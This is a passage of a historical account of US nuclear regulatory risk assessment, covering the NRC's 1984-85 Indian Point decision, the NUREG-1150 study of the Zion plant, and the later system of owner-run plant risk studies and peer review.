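
In *Power Authority's Response to the Commission's Order of July 30, 1984* (1984), the Power Authority of the State of New York quoted the judges' finding that the owners' risk estimates and the staff's "did not differ markedly". The judges therefore did not have to choose between them. This description was fair for cancer deaths, but the staff's estimate of early deaths close to the plant was about 20 times the owners'.

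The judges thought the chance of a severe release at Indian Point was "probably no greater, and may be less, than elsewhere". According to Con Edison (1984), they also found that the owners' risk study and Sandia's review had led to significant safety improvements.

Janice Moore, the staff's lawyer, summarized the rest of their advice. According to Moore (1984), in *NRC Staff Response to the Commission's Order of July 30, 1984*, all three judges wanted:

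- a study of whether unit 2 should take precautions when the National Weather Service issued a tornado watch or warning;
- a system at unit 3 for detecting loose parts;
- standard operating rules on radioactive iodine at unit 2;
- a "safety assurance program" at both units.

They saw no present need for a filtered vent or a separate containment structure, but they assumed the commissioners would reconsider if later studies showed the equipment was worthwhile.

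The staff proposed the safety assurance programme, under which the owners would keep the risk study up to date, use it to rank equipment and procedures by their importance to safety, and train their workers on the results. The staff wanted to make the study "come true". An estimate that a pump has one chance in 100 of failing is accurate only while maintenance keeps the pump that reliable.

The owners, Con Edison and the Power Authority of the State of New York, objected that the Commission had never used its authority to impose such a programme. They pointed out in *Licensees' Comments on October 2, 1984 Commission Meeting Regarding Indian Point* (1984) that they had already amended the study twice, in January 1983 and April 1984, and wanted to go on using it voluntarily. Two commissioners, Nunzio Palladino and Lando Zech, also thought the staff's proposal needed to be more specific.

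### The split over very large accidents

Frederick Shon and Oscar Paris, the board's majority, were uneasy about judging the plants by average harm per year. Moore reported their concern that an average combines accidents with very different probabilities and can make people too certain about the risk.

The staff estimated that core melts in which pressure slowly bursts unit 2's containment would cause an average of about 0.16 cancer deaths a year. That small average reflects, by the same estimates, about one chance in 750 over 40 years of operation of an accident that kills 4,700 people.

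The majority recommended that the commissioners consider such accidents in their decision, perhaps by requiring the risk to fall as the possible harm rises. The 1980 task force had discussed this kind of aversion to catastrophes. If only the average number of deaths matters, an accident that kills 100 times as many people is equally acceptable when it is 100 times rarer. Under the majority's approach it would have to be rarer still, though they did not say by how much. If the weight given to an accident grew with the square of the number of deaths, it would have to be 10,000 times rarer.

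They named Indian Point, Zion, Limerick and Salem as examples of sites where a severe accident would do more harm than at most others.

James Gleason, the chairman, dissented. He objected to singling out a few sites, since even the Union of Concerned Scientists' expert had conceded under cross-examination that 25 sites had the potential for severe consequences. He also thought the majority was reviving an argument that the commissioners had settled in 1982, when they told the parties not to discuss the harm from an accident without also discussing its probability.

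Gleason objected on legal grounds that the recommendation "seems to suggest an absolute and not the adequate protection" that the Atomic Energy Act requires. He added that the task force had written before the owners completed their risk study. He thought the extra risk reduction the task force discussed had probably already happened.

Shon and Paris replied that they were warning against looking only at the product of probability and harm, not asking anyone to ignore low probabilities. This answers Gleason's second objection, because nobody could apply a rule that demands lower risk for worse accidents without knowing the probabilities. His complaint about singling out a few sites is harder to answer, because the majority had not shown why those four should be set apart or what their owners would have to do differently.

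### The staff and the owners support Gleason

On 30 July 1984 the commissioners ordered the staff to comment on the dissent and invited the other parties to do the same. Moore called the majority's proposal "one rather ambiguous recommendation" and supported Gleason. She argued that the staff and the owners had already considered very large accidents, because both had presented risk curves as well as averages. A curve shows how likely such an accident is, but not how much it should count, which was the majority's question.

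Con Edison argued that risk is "by definition" the product of probability and consequences. John Garrick, whose firm led the study that Con Edison had helped pay for, had rejected that definition in print as misleading. The company also paraphrased the majority as saying "forget how unlikely it is that a serious accident could occur", which Shon and Paris had expressly denied.

Con Edison had a better argument about fairness between individuals. If everyone living within ten miles of any reactor faced the same small risk, Indian Point's total expected harm would be nine times the median site's, because nine times as many people lived within that distance. To equalize the totals, the owners would have to cut the risk to each of Indian Point's neighbours to one-ninth of the risk near the median plant. A regulator cannot equalize both the risk to each person and the total for each site. Commissioner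 Joseph Hendrie had raised this problem when the Commission was designing the hearing, but the majority did not discuss it.

The company also denied that an accident at Indian Point could kill hundreds or thousands of people. The owners' witnesses had testified that far less radioactive material would escape than WASH-1400 assumed, and that nobody would die early even if everyone went without shelter for 24 hours. The Power Authority of the State of New York said the overestimate was at least a factor of 1,000.

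If the owners were right, even the worst accident would do limited harm, so the judges' dispute hardly mattered. The staff accepted that the old method exaggerated releases, but they kept using it. By October 1984 they were willing to tell the commissioners that the owners' position had "some merit", which is well short of endorsing a factor of 1,000.

### Plant design and population

The commissioners asked the staff to explain the risk evidence at a briefing on 5 September 1984. Harold Denton said that the previous meeting had dwelt on population, and he wanted to show that the risk to the public depended at least as much on the plant's design.

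According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript, Frank Rowsome said that faults inside other plants were typically 10 to 100 times, and at worst 1,000 times, more likely to cause a severe release than faults inside Indian Point. The population around Indian Point was only about ten times the average, so a plant on an ordinary site could be the most dangerous in the country.

Rowsome gave an example from the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, where workers could leave certain drain valves closed after maintenance and have no way of noticing once the reactor was running. If a pipe then broke, water would collect in the wrong part of the building, and the emergency pumps would have nothing to recirculate. Denton added that auxiliary feedwater systems had differed in reliability by a factor of about 100, though all met the NRC's basic rules.

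The argument is a good reason not to judge plants by location alone, though part of the variation between plants came from differences between the studies. But a larger population nearby multiplies whatever risk the design leaves, so the wide range of designs does not settle whether a plant near a large city should have to be safer than others.

The staff made a more informative comparison between the frequency of severe releases from all causes at Indian Point and the frequency from internal faults alone at other plants. Even on this unfavourable basis, Indian Point was roughly average. But the population around it was ten times the average, so an average frequency implies about ten times the average harm to society. Moore had quoted the staff's testimony that the risk to individuals was "probably average to well below average", while the risk to society was "probably average to above average".

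Rowsome told the commissioners that other plants had equally adverse surroundings. Commissioner Frederick Bernthal replied that Rowsome should say two other plants, Zion and Limerick.

In their briefing slides, the staff conceded that risk studies could not be used reliably to estimate a plant's total risk or to compare totals between plants, because too many uncertain features affected the totals. In 1981 the commissioners had said that such a comparison would be the main basis for their decision. The staff advised them to rely instead on the whole body of evidence, including the weaknesses the studies had exposed and the design features engineers could check.

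### Testing the limit of one death a year

Rowsome based his rough upper limit of about one early death a year on an assumed frequency of one core melt in 1,000 years, rather than on the risk studies' melt frequencies.

The result depends on what happens to the containment and to the people nearby. The table uses the staff's estimates of harm at unit 2 to show the result under different assumptions.

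| Assumptions | Early deaths per accident | Melts per 1,000 years | Early deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor water bypasses the containment, people evacuate | 1,300 | 1 | 1.3 |
| An earthquake destroys the containment, people evacuate | 2,300 | 1 | 2.3 |
| An earthquake destroys the containment, everyone stays outdoors for 24 hours | 8,620 | 1 | 8.6 |
| The same, with the highest melt rate consistent with the record | 8,620 | 3 | 26 |

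The third row uses the staff's own assumption for earthquakes. Cancer deaths would add at least eight a year, bringing the total to about 17, above the ten a year at which Rowsome would start to think about closing a reactor. The total therefore stays below his limit only if people can leave or officials can move them.

The melt rate of one in 1,000 reactor-years added less safety margin than it seemed to, because it was also the staff's own estimate for unit 2 before the repairs. Nearly all of the margin came from assuming that every melt would cause one of the worst releases, which was extremely pessimistic. After the repairs, the staff expected an earthquake to break the containment less than once in a million reactor-years. It is hard to believe that the true average was anywhere near 17 deaths a year, but the operating record cannot rule it out without some judgement about how often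 containments fail.

The limit was also an average, so it could not address the point Shon and Paris had raised. A rate of one melt in 1,000 years gives about a 4 percent chance of a melt during 40 years of operation. On Rowsome's assumptions, that melt would kill more than 1,000 people. Few members of the public would regard a 4 percent chance of this as equivalent to one death a year.

### The safety goals

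The commissioners had barred the staff from using the preliminary safety goals to make decisions during a trial period, but the staff presented a comparison with the goals anyway. Before the repairs, some of their estimates for early deaths within a mile of the plant were above the goal and others were below it. Even after the repairs, the margin was small.

The choice of distance made a large difference to the calculated risk. Averaged over everyone within 50 miles, the two units added only 2.5 parts per million to the ordinary risk of accidental death, but within a mile, where the goal applied, they added at least 100 times as much. Early deaths would happen mostly near the plant, so a wider circle includes millions of people who face almost none of this risk.

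In its comments on the dissent, Con Edison relied on the 50-mile figure but mistakenly converted 2.5 parts per million to 0.0000025 percent instead of 0.00025 percent. It also understated the percentage for cancer by a factor of about 100. Both risks are still very small after correction.

The owners' estimates were further below the goals. In *Licensees' Comments on September 5, 1984 Commission Meeting Regarding Indian Point* (1984), Con Edison and the Power Authority of the State of New York argued that the staff's estimate of early deaths would also have been well below the goal if the staff had used a more realistic evacuation model and left out the earthquake that destroys the containment.

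They had some support on the second point, because the staff said in October that they had exaggerated the earthquake threat to the building. The first point is less convincing, because an earthquake strong enough to wreck a reactor would probably also wreck roads and telephones. Assuming an orderly evacuation would therefore not be more realistic.

### The cost of reducing the risk

The staff gave the commissioners these estimates of what the main options would cost and what the reduction in risk would be worth:

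| Option | Cost | Value of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| The owners' four repairs | About $1 million | About $250 million |
| Filtered vents and similar equipment | $30 million to $100 million | $3 million to $20 million |
| Closing a unit | $4 billion to $5 billion for replacement power | Between a 41st and a 100th of the cost |

The last row implies that the risk remaining after the repairs was worth roughly $40 million to $120 million. A separate calculation gives a similar figure. The staff estimated that accidents at unit 2 would give the public a combined radiation dose averaging 2,600 person-rem a year. If avoiding each person-rem is worth $1,000, and contamination costs another $281,000 a year, the remaining risk is worth about $2.9 million a year, or $86 million over 30 years.

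Rowsome said the repairs were worth about ten times the combined cost of the risk studies, reviews and hearings. He told the commissioners that litigation had, in this case, "proved to be a cost-effective enterprise".

The hearings themselves did little to bring about the repairs. The owners agreed to the repairs in the autumn of 1982, before the board started taking evidence on risk in January 1983. The owners' analysts and Sandia's reviewers had found the weaknesses by then, though the prospect of a hearing gave everyone a reason to look for them.

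The case for the repairs holds even if the estimates of risk and cost were far off. Much of the repairs' estimated value came from reducing the risk from earthquakes and hurricanes, the least certain part of the calculation. If the staff had overestimated the risk tenfold, the repairs would still have been worth about 25 times their cost. The owners never published an exact cost, but doubling or tripling it would not change the conclusion.

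The case against filtered vents is weaker because their cost and estimated value are closer together. If the staff had underestimated the remaining risk tenfold, the equipment would have been worth $30 million to $200 million, about equal to its cost or more. The staff acknowledged that some of the options fell in a "gray area".

They also gave reasons to expect an error in the other direction. Their calculations left out some of the owners' recent improvements, including stronger ceiling panels in the control room, and probably overstated how much radioactive material would escape. A filtered vent would also do little good, however large the risk, if the main danger was a steam explosion or a sudden rise in pressure.

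The Union of Concerned Scientists and the New York Public Interest Research Group had recommended the kind of vent planned for Barsebäck, a Swedish plant. The Power Authority of the State of New York replied that Barsebäck had a different type of reactor, with a containment less than half the size of Indian Point's, and would therefore reach a dangerous pressure sooner. Nobody had analysed how the Swedish design would work at Indian Point, and no commercial plant in the United States had a filtered vent.

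NRC rules also required proof that new equipment at an existing plant would give "substantial, additional protection". At a second briefing, on 2 October 1984, the staff said that a vent would add little safety to a containment like Indian Point's and would bring risks of its own. They had "searched high and low" for worthwhile additions and concluded that the evidence pointed overwhelmingly to "no undue risk".

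James Asselstine reminded the other commissioners that the staff were only one party to the case. He and Bernthal wanted to hear from the other parties as well. Denton pointed out that the board had already done so, in hearings with more than 200 witnesses.

### The commissioners' decision

The commissioners affirmed their decision on 25 April 1985 and signed it on 7 May, more than five and a half years after the Union's petition. They let both reactors keep running and did not require filtered vents. The Commission's secretary, Chilk (1985), in *Staff Requirements*, listed four tasks that the decision gave to the staff:

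- Study whether high winds could damage unit 2's control and diesel generator buildings, and whether debris from nearby structures could hit those buildings or a water storage tank.
- Follow research and experience with filtered vents, in case they proved useful at Indian Point.
- Report within 60 days on whether anyone had corrected the faults in emergency planning that the board and the commissioners had identified.
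- Cancel the special requirements that Denton had imposed on Indian Point in February 1980, except those that other rules or licence conditions also required.

The study of high winds followed up a specific weakness that the owners' analysts had found and the board had wanted the staff to pursue. The order on emergency planning did not depend on a risk estimate either. The commissioners wanted the faults in the planning corrected, even though Rowsome had told them that evacuating in advance made little difference to the number of deaths.

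The risk estimates mattered more to the other two tasks, because waiting for more research on filtered vents and cancelling Denton's requirements each made sense only if the remaining risk was modest. Denton had kept his requirements in force until the commissioners decided the case, although the owners had asked about changing them. For both tasks, the commissioners needed to know only that the risk was fairly low, and evidence about the plant's backup power and strong containments supported that conclusion without an exact core melt frequency.

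Chilk listed no task that would put the majority's approach to very large accidents into effect. The safety assurance programme was not on the list either. Under the staff's proposal, the commissioners would have had to approve the programme, so its absence suggests that they did not require it.

The staff had until 18 June 1985 to cancel Denton's requirements. After that, Indian Point would have to meet only its other licence conditions and the rules for similar reactors, although more people lived around it than around any other nuclear site in the country.

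## The regulator's own study of the Zion plant, 1987 to 1990

In February 1987 the NRC published the first draft of a successor to WASH-1400. It covered five plants: Zion, Sequoyah in Tennessee, Grand Gulf in Mississippi, and the two that Rasmussen's team had studied, Surry and Peach Bottom. The NRC issued a second draft in 1989 and the final version, *Severe Accident Risks*, in December 1990. Engineers usually call it by its report number, NUREG-1150.

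Zion had two risk studies, one paid for by the owner and one by the regulator. For the regulator's study, M. B. Sattison and K. W. Hall of the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory estimated how often the core would melt, and Brookhaven estimated what would happen to the containment and the public. *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* (Park, Cazzoli and colleagues, 1993) describes Brookhaven's work in detail. Brookhaven adapted a model that Sandia had built for Surry, partly to find out whether another laboratory could use Sandia's methods.

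### What the NRC took from the owner's study

The second study was not independent of the first. The contractors built new models for the other four plants, but at Zion they started from the 1981 study, which let the NRC include the plant at "a greatly reduced level of effort and cost". The NRC's appendix on methods explains what they kept and what they changed:

| Part of the 1981 study | What the NRC's analysts did with it |
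|---|---|
| 59 internal initiating events in 13 categories | Kept them, merging some categories to make 11 |
| Event trees | Kept them as a basis but modified every one |
| Failure probabilities of systems | Took most of them directly, after checking the plant's current layout |
| Equipment failure data | Took them directly |
| Errors in maintenance and in following emergency procedures | Took them directly, after checking that the procedures had not changed much |
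| Operators' chances of recovering failed equipment | Made new estimates |

Many of the changes to the event trees came from the Sandia review by Berry and colleagues. The analysts needed new failure probabilities for a few systems, including component cooling water, but assembled most of them from parts of the owner's work. The NRC's estimate is therefore roughly the 1981 model with Sandia's corrections and newer evidence on pump seals.

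An error in the owner's failure data would appear in both studies, so agreement between them proves little. A large difference is more informative because it must come from the few parts that the NRC's analysts changed.

### The frequencies side by side

The NRC's analysts covered earthquakes and fires only at Surry and Peach Bottom, so a fair comparison for Zion has to exclude both hazards. Without earthquakes, the 1981 study's mean falls from 52 core melts per million reactor-years to about 46.

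| Estimate for internal faults at Zion | Mean core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Owner's study, 1981 | 46 |
| Berry and colleagues, 1984 | About 360 |
| NUREG-1150, second draft (1989) and final version (1990) | 340 |
| NUREG-1150, final version, allowing for changes to the plant in 1989 | 62 |

In the NRC's *Analysis of core damage frequency* (1990), the Idaho analysts gave a mean of 340, with 90 percent bounds of 110 and 840. The owner's mean is less than half the lower bound. The bounds are too narrow because they reflect uncertainty about only six issues. The two means also differ slightly in what they measure, because the NRC counted "core damage", which includes accidents where operators restore cooling before the fuel melts through the vessel.

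Accidents in which lost cooling water led to leaking pump seals made up 86 percent of the NRC's estimate of how often the core would melt. Without them, the estimate falls to about 47 melts per million reactor-years, almost exactly the owner's figure, so nearly all the disagreement was about one kind of accident. The match doesn't show that 47 is right, because the two studies used much of the same data.

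### How the seals fail

Each of Zion's four main coolant pumps has a shaft that passes from high-pressure reactor water into the containment. Three stacked seals limit leakage along the shaft. The charging pumps inject cool water into the seals, and component cooling water flows through a heat exchanger beside the shaft. Either supply is enough to protect the seals from the heat of the reactor water.

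Both protections depended on component cooling water, because the charging pumps needed it to cool their lubricating oil. Component cooling water passed its heat to the service water system, so losing either system could remove both protections. Hot reactor water would then rise along the shaft, distort the seal faces and weaken their rubbery O-rings. Berry and colleagues had worked out that the emergency pumps meant to replace the leaking water would overheat too.

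The NRC consulted three experts, one each from its own staff, Westinghouse and Atomic Energy of Canada, to settle the earlier dispute over how fast each pump would leak. Sandia's reviewers had assumed about 300 gallons a minute, and the competing estimate was 10 to 13. The experts agreed on a diagram of the ways the rings could fail and then gave separate probabilities, which the analysts averaged.

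For a plant with four pumps and the existing O-rings, the experts on average gave a 27 percent chance that the seals would hold and each pump would leak 21 gallons a minute, close to the company's figure. They leaned towards Sandia's figure, giving about a 66 percent chance that the leak would reach 250 gallons a minute from each pump. They thought the seals would last at least 90 minutes, about twice as long as Sandia's reviewers had assumed.

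Whether the seals hold probably depends more on their design, which is fixed, than on chance in a given accident. The analysts for Sequoyah, which had the same seals, treated it that way. If this is also true at Zion, the mean of 340 is an average of two very different melt frequencies, about 47 per million if the seals hold and about 450 per million if they fail. The lower bound of 110 would then be too high, since the experts gave the seals a 27 percent chance of holding.

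### Hoses and a new procedure

In the spring of 1989, Commonwealth Edison committed to breaking the link between the two supplies. Its staff placed hoses, fittings and tools near the charging pumps so that operators could cool the pumps' oil with water from the fire protection system. The company also wrote a procedure for making the connection, with a diagram of the valves and pipes, and finished both tasks that April.

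It also promised heat-resistant O-rings, but Westinghouse still could not supply them in May 1990. The three experts thought the seals' chance of holding would rise to about 80 percent with the new rings.

To allow for the hoses and the procedure, the NRC's analysts lowered their estimate of the chance that operators would fail to restore cooling from 13 percent to 1 percent. That one change cut the estimated melt frequency from 340 to 62 per million reactor-years. The analysts did not know the exact design or training, so they took the 1 percent figure from a task they considered comparable, starting "feed and bleed" cooling.

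The analysts gave the borrowed figure a wide range, with an upper bound of about 4 percent. Even at 4 percent, the total would be roughly 100 to 130 per million, less than half the original estimate, so the improvement is more certain than the figure of 62.

Sandia had published its warning in May 1984, almost five years before Commonwealth Edison supplied the hoses. The owners of Indian Point had agreed within months to repair the main weaknesses there. Commonwealth Edison had disputed Sandia's numbers, but such a simple remedy would have been sensible even if the risk was much lower than the reviewers thought.

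### Harm to the public

The NRC's analysts also recalculated the average harm from accidents that begin inside the plant:

| Average per year of operation at Zion | Before the 1989 changes | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Early deaths | 0.00011 | 0.00002 |
| All deaths within 50 miles | 0.011 | 0.0033 |
| All deaths in the whole region | 0.024 | 0.0081 |
| Combined radiation dose within 50 miles, in person-rem | 55 | 17 |

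Over the whole region, that is about one death every 40 years before the changes and about one every 120 years after them. The estimated death rate fell by two-thirds, less than the melt frequency did, because the changes did not address rarer accidents that do more damage to the containment.

These figures cannot confirm or refute the owner's estimate of harm, because the NRC's analysts left earthquakes out at Zion, and earthquakes contributed most to the harm in the 1981 study. In *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, Taylor (1990) sent the commissioners a report by a committee of outside reviewers. The committee called the omission of external events from the analysis of three of the five plants a deficiency, and thought the fire analysis should have covered all five.

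The owner's analysts had expected the containment building to survive more than 99 percent of core melts, though their figure, unlike the NRC's, included external events. The NRC's analysts thought the building would stay intact in about 74 percent of melts and fail late in another 24 percent. Late failures would release little radioactive material. Most of the harm would come from the remaining 2 percent, in which the building failed early or radioactive material bypassed it. At 340 melts per million reactor-years, there would be about seven such early failures or bypasses.

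Leaking pump seals cause melts, but they may also make a melt less dangerous by lowering the pressure in the reactor vessel. If the vessel fails at high pressure, it can spray molten fuel into the containment and suddenly heat the air there. This was a major cause of early containment failure in the first draft of NUREG-1150. The second draft concluded that the pressure would probably fall before the vessel failed, partly because of leaking seals. It also predicted lower pressures in the containment and estimated that the building was stronger, so it rated early failure much less likely.

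Park and colleagues found that Zion's risk from internal faults was of the same order of magnitude as the estimates in WASH-1400, whose pressurized water reactor was Surry. The new estimate for Surry was generally lower than the old one. They attributed Zion's higher risk to more frequent core melts and to the larger population nearby. The hoses dealt with much of the core melt problem but did not affect the risk due to the larger population.

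### The experts and their reviewers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysts relied on expert opinion wherever they lacked data or trustworthy calculations. Critics of the study's first draft objected that the analysts had collected these opinions too informally, so the analysts started again with a stricter procedure, which the commission described in the final version.

Seven panels of three to ten experts considered the most important questions. Specialists trained them in estimating probabilities and gave them practice questions with known answers, to counter overconfidence. The experts then had one to four months to prepare. They discussed their methods but gave their estimates in private, to avoid pressure to conform. The analysts gave every expert's answer equal weight.

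The outside committee, led by Herbert Kouts, had nine members, including Norman Rasmussen. The members preferred this procedure to the usual alternative, in which individual analysts make judgements without always explaining them. But they considered it less defensible than experiments or well-tested computer models, and doubted that another set of experts would give the same answers. They thought the panels had too many analysts and too few people with practical engineering experience. Some experts had to supply several thousand numbers.

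The committee also found cases where the analysts had gone beyond what the experts told them. The experts on containment strength had considered pressure that rose over hours. Sandia's staff later extended their answers to pressure that rose within seconds, without consulting the panel again. On another question, whether a hot pipe would burst before the reactor vessel failed, only one of three experts gave a probability distribution, and the committee could not tell how the analysts had combined it with the other two experts' general statements.

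The pump seals worried the committee for a different reason. Its members said they felt "uneasy" about relying on such divided opinion for something engineers could measure by experiment.

The analysts used two sets of estimates of how often earthquakes would shake the ground at Surry and Peach Bottom, one that the NRC paid Lawrence Livermore to produce and one from the power industry's Electric Power Research Institute.

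| Mean core melts from earthquakes, per million reactor-years | Livermore's estimates of shaking | The industry's estimates of shaking |
|---|---|---|
| Surry | 116 | 25 |
| Peach Bottom | 77 | 3.1 |

The committee traced the difference mainly to one of the five experts Livermore had asked to assign weights to eight models of how shaking weakens with distance. He gave all his weight to a model he had created, which the other four gave no weight. Averaged across the five experts, that model's weight was 20 percent, enough to make Livermore's estimates consistently higher than the industry's.

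Even so, the committee recommended that the NRC publish the study soon. It wanted the final version to include the changes at Zion, because it thought a risk study was mainly useful for revealing weaknesses that the owner could repair.

### Why the owner's estimate was lower

Changes to the plant explain why the estimate fell from 340 to 62, but they cannot explain its earlier rise from 46 to 340. The NRC's analysts had reviewed Zion's operating history and found nothing that would invalidate the owner's data, and the procedures had not changed significantly.

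Differences in method also explain little, because the regulator's analysts used the owner's method and got almost the same result for everything except the cooling-water accidents.

Newer knowledge is a better explanation. The NRC's *Perspectives on Frequency of Core Damage* (1990) lists pump seal failure among the accidents that engineers had come to understand better since WASH-1400. Including it raised the estimated frequency of small leaks at Surry tenfold. Rasmussen's government-funded team had also underestimated this danger.

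But Commonwealth Edison's analysts already knew in 1981 that the seals could leak. They misjudged how long the emergency pumps could run without cooling water, and the company corrected that mistake a year later. The analysts could therefore have avoided much of the error by asking the plant's engineers about the pumps, without waiting for new research.

The owner's funding of the study may have made its analysts less inclined to look for such errors, but there is little direct evidence that it did. The same firm missed a similar cooling-water accident at Indian Point, in a study that still gave its clients uncomfortably high melt frequencies. The repeated omission therefore looks more like a blind spot than an attempt to please the owner.

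The company's financial interest more plausibly influenced what happened after Sandia found the error. In 1983, the company had calculated the frequency of an unrecovered loss of component cooling water. The NRC's final estimate for core melts from seal accidents, after a loss of component cooling water or service water, was almost 90 times that frequency. Some of the difference came from honest disagreement about the seals and the pipes, but the errors that Sandia's reviewers had pointed out in the company's calculation made the risk look smaller.

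## Risk studies by plant owners since 1985

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished its own study of Zion in 1990. By then it had asked the owner of every American nuclear plant to examine the plant's accident risk, as Commonwealth Edison had done for Zion in 1981. Owners' studies became the usual source of risk estimates, and the NRC staff could no longer check each one as closely as they had checked the first few.

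### What the studies could be trusted for

In its 1984 survey of the method, the NRC distinguished what analysts learn about a plant from the numbers they calculate. The contributors included Jack Hickman, who had supervised Sandia's review of Indian Point, and Robert Budnitz of the Lewis group. They thought that missing one unusual failure would probably not change the list of a plant's main accidents.

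The contributors trusted the numbers less, partly because failure records were poor for anything that happened less than once in 1,000 reactor-years. Unlike the records for common faults, those for rare ones probably did not reflect errors in design and construction. The contributors warned decision-makers not to take a best estimate as given.

GAO's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1985), the agency's second report to Congress on the subject, similarly advised the NRC not to make estimates of total risk the sole or primary basis for a decision, and the NRC agreed. The auditors thought the NRC was using risk studies reasonably. They described a utility that had found that the failure of either of two relays could disable an emergency power system, and had quickly fixed the fault.

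GAO also reported that the NRC's reviews of four major utility studies had cost $200,000 to $600,000 each and taken from nine months to more than 18 months. Owners later sent in 75 studies covering 108 reactors. At those prices, reviewing them all would have cost $15 million to $45 million.

### Every plant examines itself

In August 1985, three months after signing the Indian Point decision, the commissioners issued a policy on severe accidents. They concluded that existing plants posed no undue risk, but that a systematic search of each plant could find weaknesses that were cheap to repair. The NRC staff put the policy into effect on 23 November 1988 with a letter to all owners, *Individual Plant Examination for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1988).

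Owners could use a risk study, a simpler method developed by the industry, or another method that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff accepted. A risk study had to cover core damage and the containment's response, but did not have to cover harm to the public. The first round covered only faults and floods inside the plant. The commission extended the request to earthquakes, fires and other external events in June 1991.

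The staff wanted the owners' engineers to do as much of the work as possible, so that the people running each plant would learn from it. This could help prevent mistakes like the one about the emergency pumps at Zion. The letter also asked for an independent review by people inside the company.

Owners sent the NRC their results and kept the detailed analysis. They also decided which weaknesses were worth correcting, although the NRC staff could disagree. The staff could order any change a plant needed to meet existing rules, whatever the cost. Any further change still had to add substantial protection and justify its cost.

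The staff checked whether each owner had searched adequately for weaknesses, but usually noted in their evaluations that they had not tried to validate the owner's detailed findings or numbers. This review was enough for finding cheap repairs, but it was a weaker basis for using the numbers to relax safety requirements, which owners soon wanted to do. The 1988 letter had listed relaxing requirements among the benefits of a risk study, along with the chance for an owner to show that a safety concern raised at other plants did not justify changes at its own.

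### Similar plants, different results

In August 2000, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had petitioned in 1979 to close Indian Point, published *Failing the Grade*, a critique of these studies by David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer on its staff. Lochbaum (2000) argued that the NRC had made owners do the calculations without setting minimum standards, and quoted the agency's 1998 admission that it "has not developed its own formal standard nor endorsed an industry standard". Owners defined core damage differently, some by the water level in the vessel and others by the temperature of the fuel's metal cladding.

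Lochbaum compared the results for plants of the same or similar design:

| Plants | What the owners estimated | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Callaway and Wolf Creek | Core damage after a flood in the same electrical room | 10 times as likely at Callaway |
| Callaway and Wolf Creek | Core damage after a small pipe break | 20 times as likely at Callaway |
| Indian Point 2 and 3 | All core damage | 27 percent more likely at unit 3 |
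| Indian Point 2 and 3 | Burst valves let reactor water out of the containment | 89 percent more likely at unit 3 |
| Sequoyah and Watts Bar | All core damage, first estimate | Almost 9 times as likely at Watts Bar |
| Sequoyah and Watts Bar | All core damage, after a recalculation for Watts Bar | Twice as likely at Watts Bar |

The Indian Point comparison is the weakest because a difference of 27 percent means little when the NRC had put the uncertainty in such estimates at a factor of ten. Callaway and Wolf Creek are better evidence because their builders used the same blueprints. Lochbaum attributed the gap between their results to different methods and assumptions, though differences in procedures or maintenance could explain part of it. Still, an owner relying on one of these studies might spend money on a weakness that the other owner's analysts hardly noticed.

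The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) first estimated that Watts Bar would have one core-damage accident in 3,030 reactor-years, about three times the rate the NRC set as its goal. Its second estimate, one in 12,500, narrowly met the goal. Lochbaum suggested that the TVA had adjusted the inputs until it got an acceptable answer, but he did not identify the changes. The estimate for Zion had fallen by even more in 1989, and that reduction was justified.

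Lochbaum also compared one estimate with reported failures. Boiling water reactors have a backup system that pumps a neutron-absorbing liquid into the core if the control rods fail. The owner of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania had estimated that the system would fail once in 16,666 attempts. From that rate and the usual testing schedule, Lochbaum calculated that the country's 35 such reactors should together report one failure every 40 to 119 years. A quick search turned up three reports in less than two years, including one from Susquehanna, where both pumps were out of order. At another plant, Big Rock Point, the system had been useless for at least 13 years.

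The three reports do not give a reliable failure rate, because a system that is officially "inoperable" may still work in an emergency and Big Rock Point was an unusually old plant. But if the owner's figure had been right for all the reactors, even one report in that time would have been surprising.

He complained more broadly that analysts assumed plants had no design errors, although owners had reported 3,540 of them between 1985 and 1994. The NRC's research director, Ashok Thadani, had conceded in 1999 that risk studies did not deal with such errors. He called this "a recognized weakness" but said design errors were not random and so did not suit a calculation of probabilities. In principle, analysts could treat hidden design errors as fixed but unknown, as they already treated a plant's core melt frequency. But it is difficult to find evidence for how common and how serious the undiscovered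 errors are.

### Standards and peer review

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the first standard for reactor risk studies in 2002. It covered accidents that begin inside the plant. A combined edition with the American Nuclear Society added fires, earthquakes and other external events, and the NRC endorsed it in 2009 with some qualifications.

The checks on an operating plant's study now work like this:

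1. The owner's analysts build or update the study to meet the standard, which has hundreds of requirements. Analysts must cover certain subjects but can choose their own methods.
2. The owner arranges a peer review, following guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Reviewers may not assess their own work.
3. The reviewers read the study and usually spend about a week with the analysts. They judge how well the study meets each requirement and record significant faults as "findings".
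4. The owner corrects the faults. A second independent team can confirm the corrections and close the findings.
5. If the owner wants the NRC to approve a change on the strength of the study, it reports the results of the review and any findings that remain open. The NRC staff judge the study using Regulatory Guide 1.200, the agency's guide to deciding whether a risk study is good enough for a particular decision.

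Plant owners pay for the reviews of their risk studies and usually organize them through an association of companies with the same type of reactor. The reviewers are mostly engineers from other utilities and consulting firms, and the NRC does not choose them. They know the subject well, but they work in the same industry as the owner, and a utility that supplies reviewers will need reviewers for its own study.

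Under the guide, a peer review largely replaces a detailed NRC review of the basic study. The staff concentrate on the assumptions that matter to the owner's request and on the problems the reviewers found. This saves a great deal of work, but it is a much lighter check than the early studies received. A team of six working for a week puts in about 1.5 person-months, not counting preparation, while Sandia's reviewers spent about 20 person-months on Indian Point.

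The Idaho laboratory maintains a simplified risk model of each operating plant for the NRC as a separate check. NRC staff use these models to judge how serious an equipment fault or operating error was. However, analysts adjust the models after comparing them with the owners' studies, so the two are not fully independent.

The new system addressed Lochbaum's main complaint by giving owners a minimum standard, a common definition of core damage and outside reviewers. It did not solve the problem of undiscovered design errors. Two teams can also meet the standard with different methods and get different numbers. Owners generally keep the full studies private, so outside critics still cannot check them in detail.

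These gaps matter more because owners now use the studies to justify changes in how they run their plants. By 2000 the NRC had let the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa test certain valves every ten years instead of every two. Some owners now have permission to calculate how long a safety system may stay out of service for repairs, up to 30 days. An owner seeking such permission benefits directly from a low estimate of risk.

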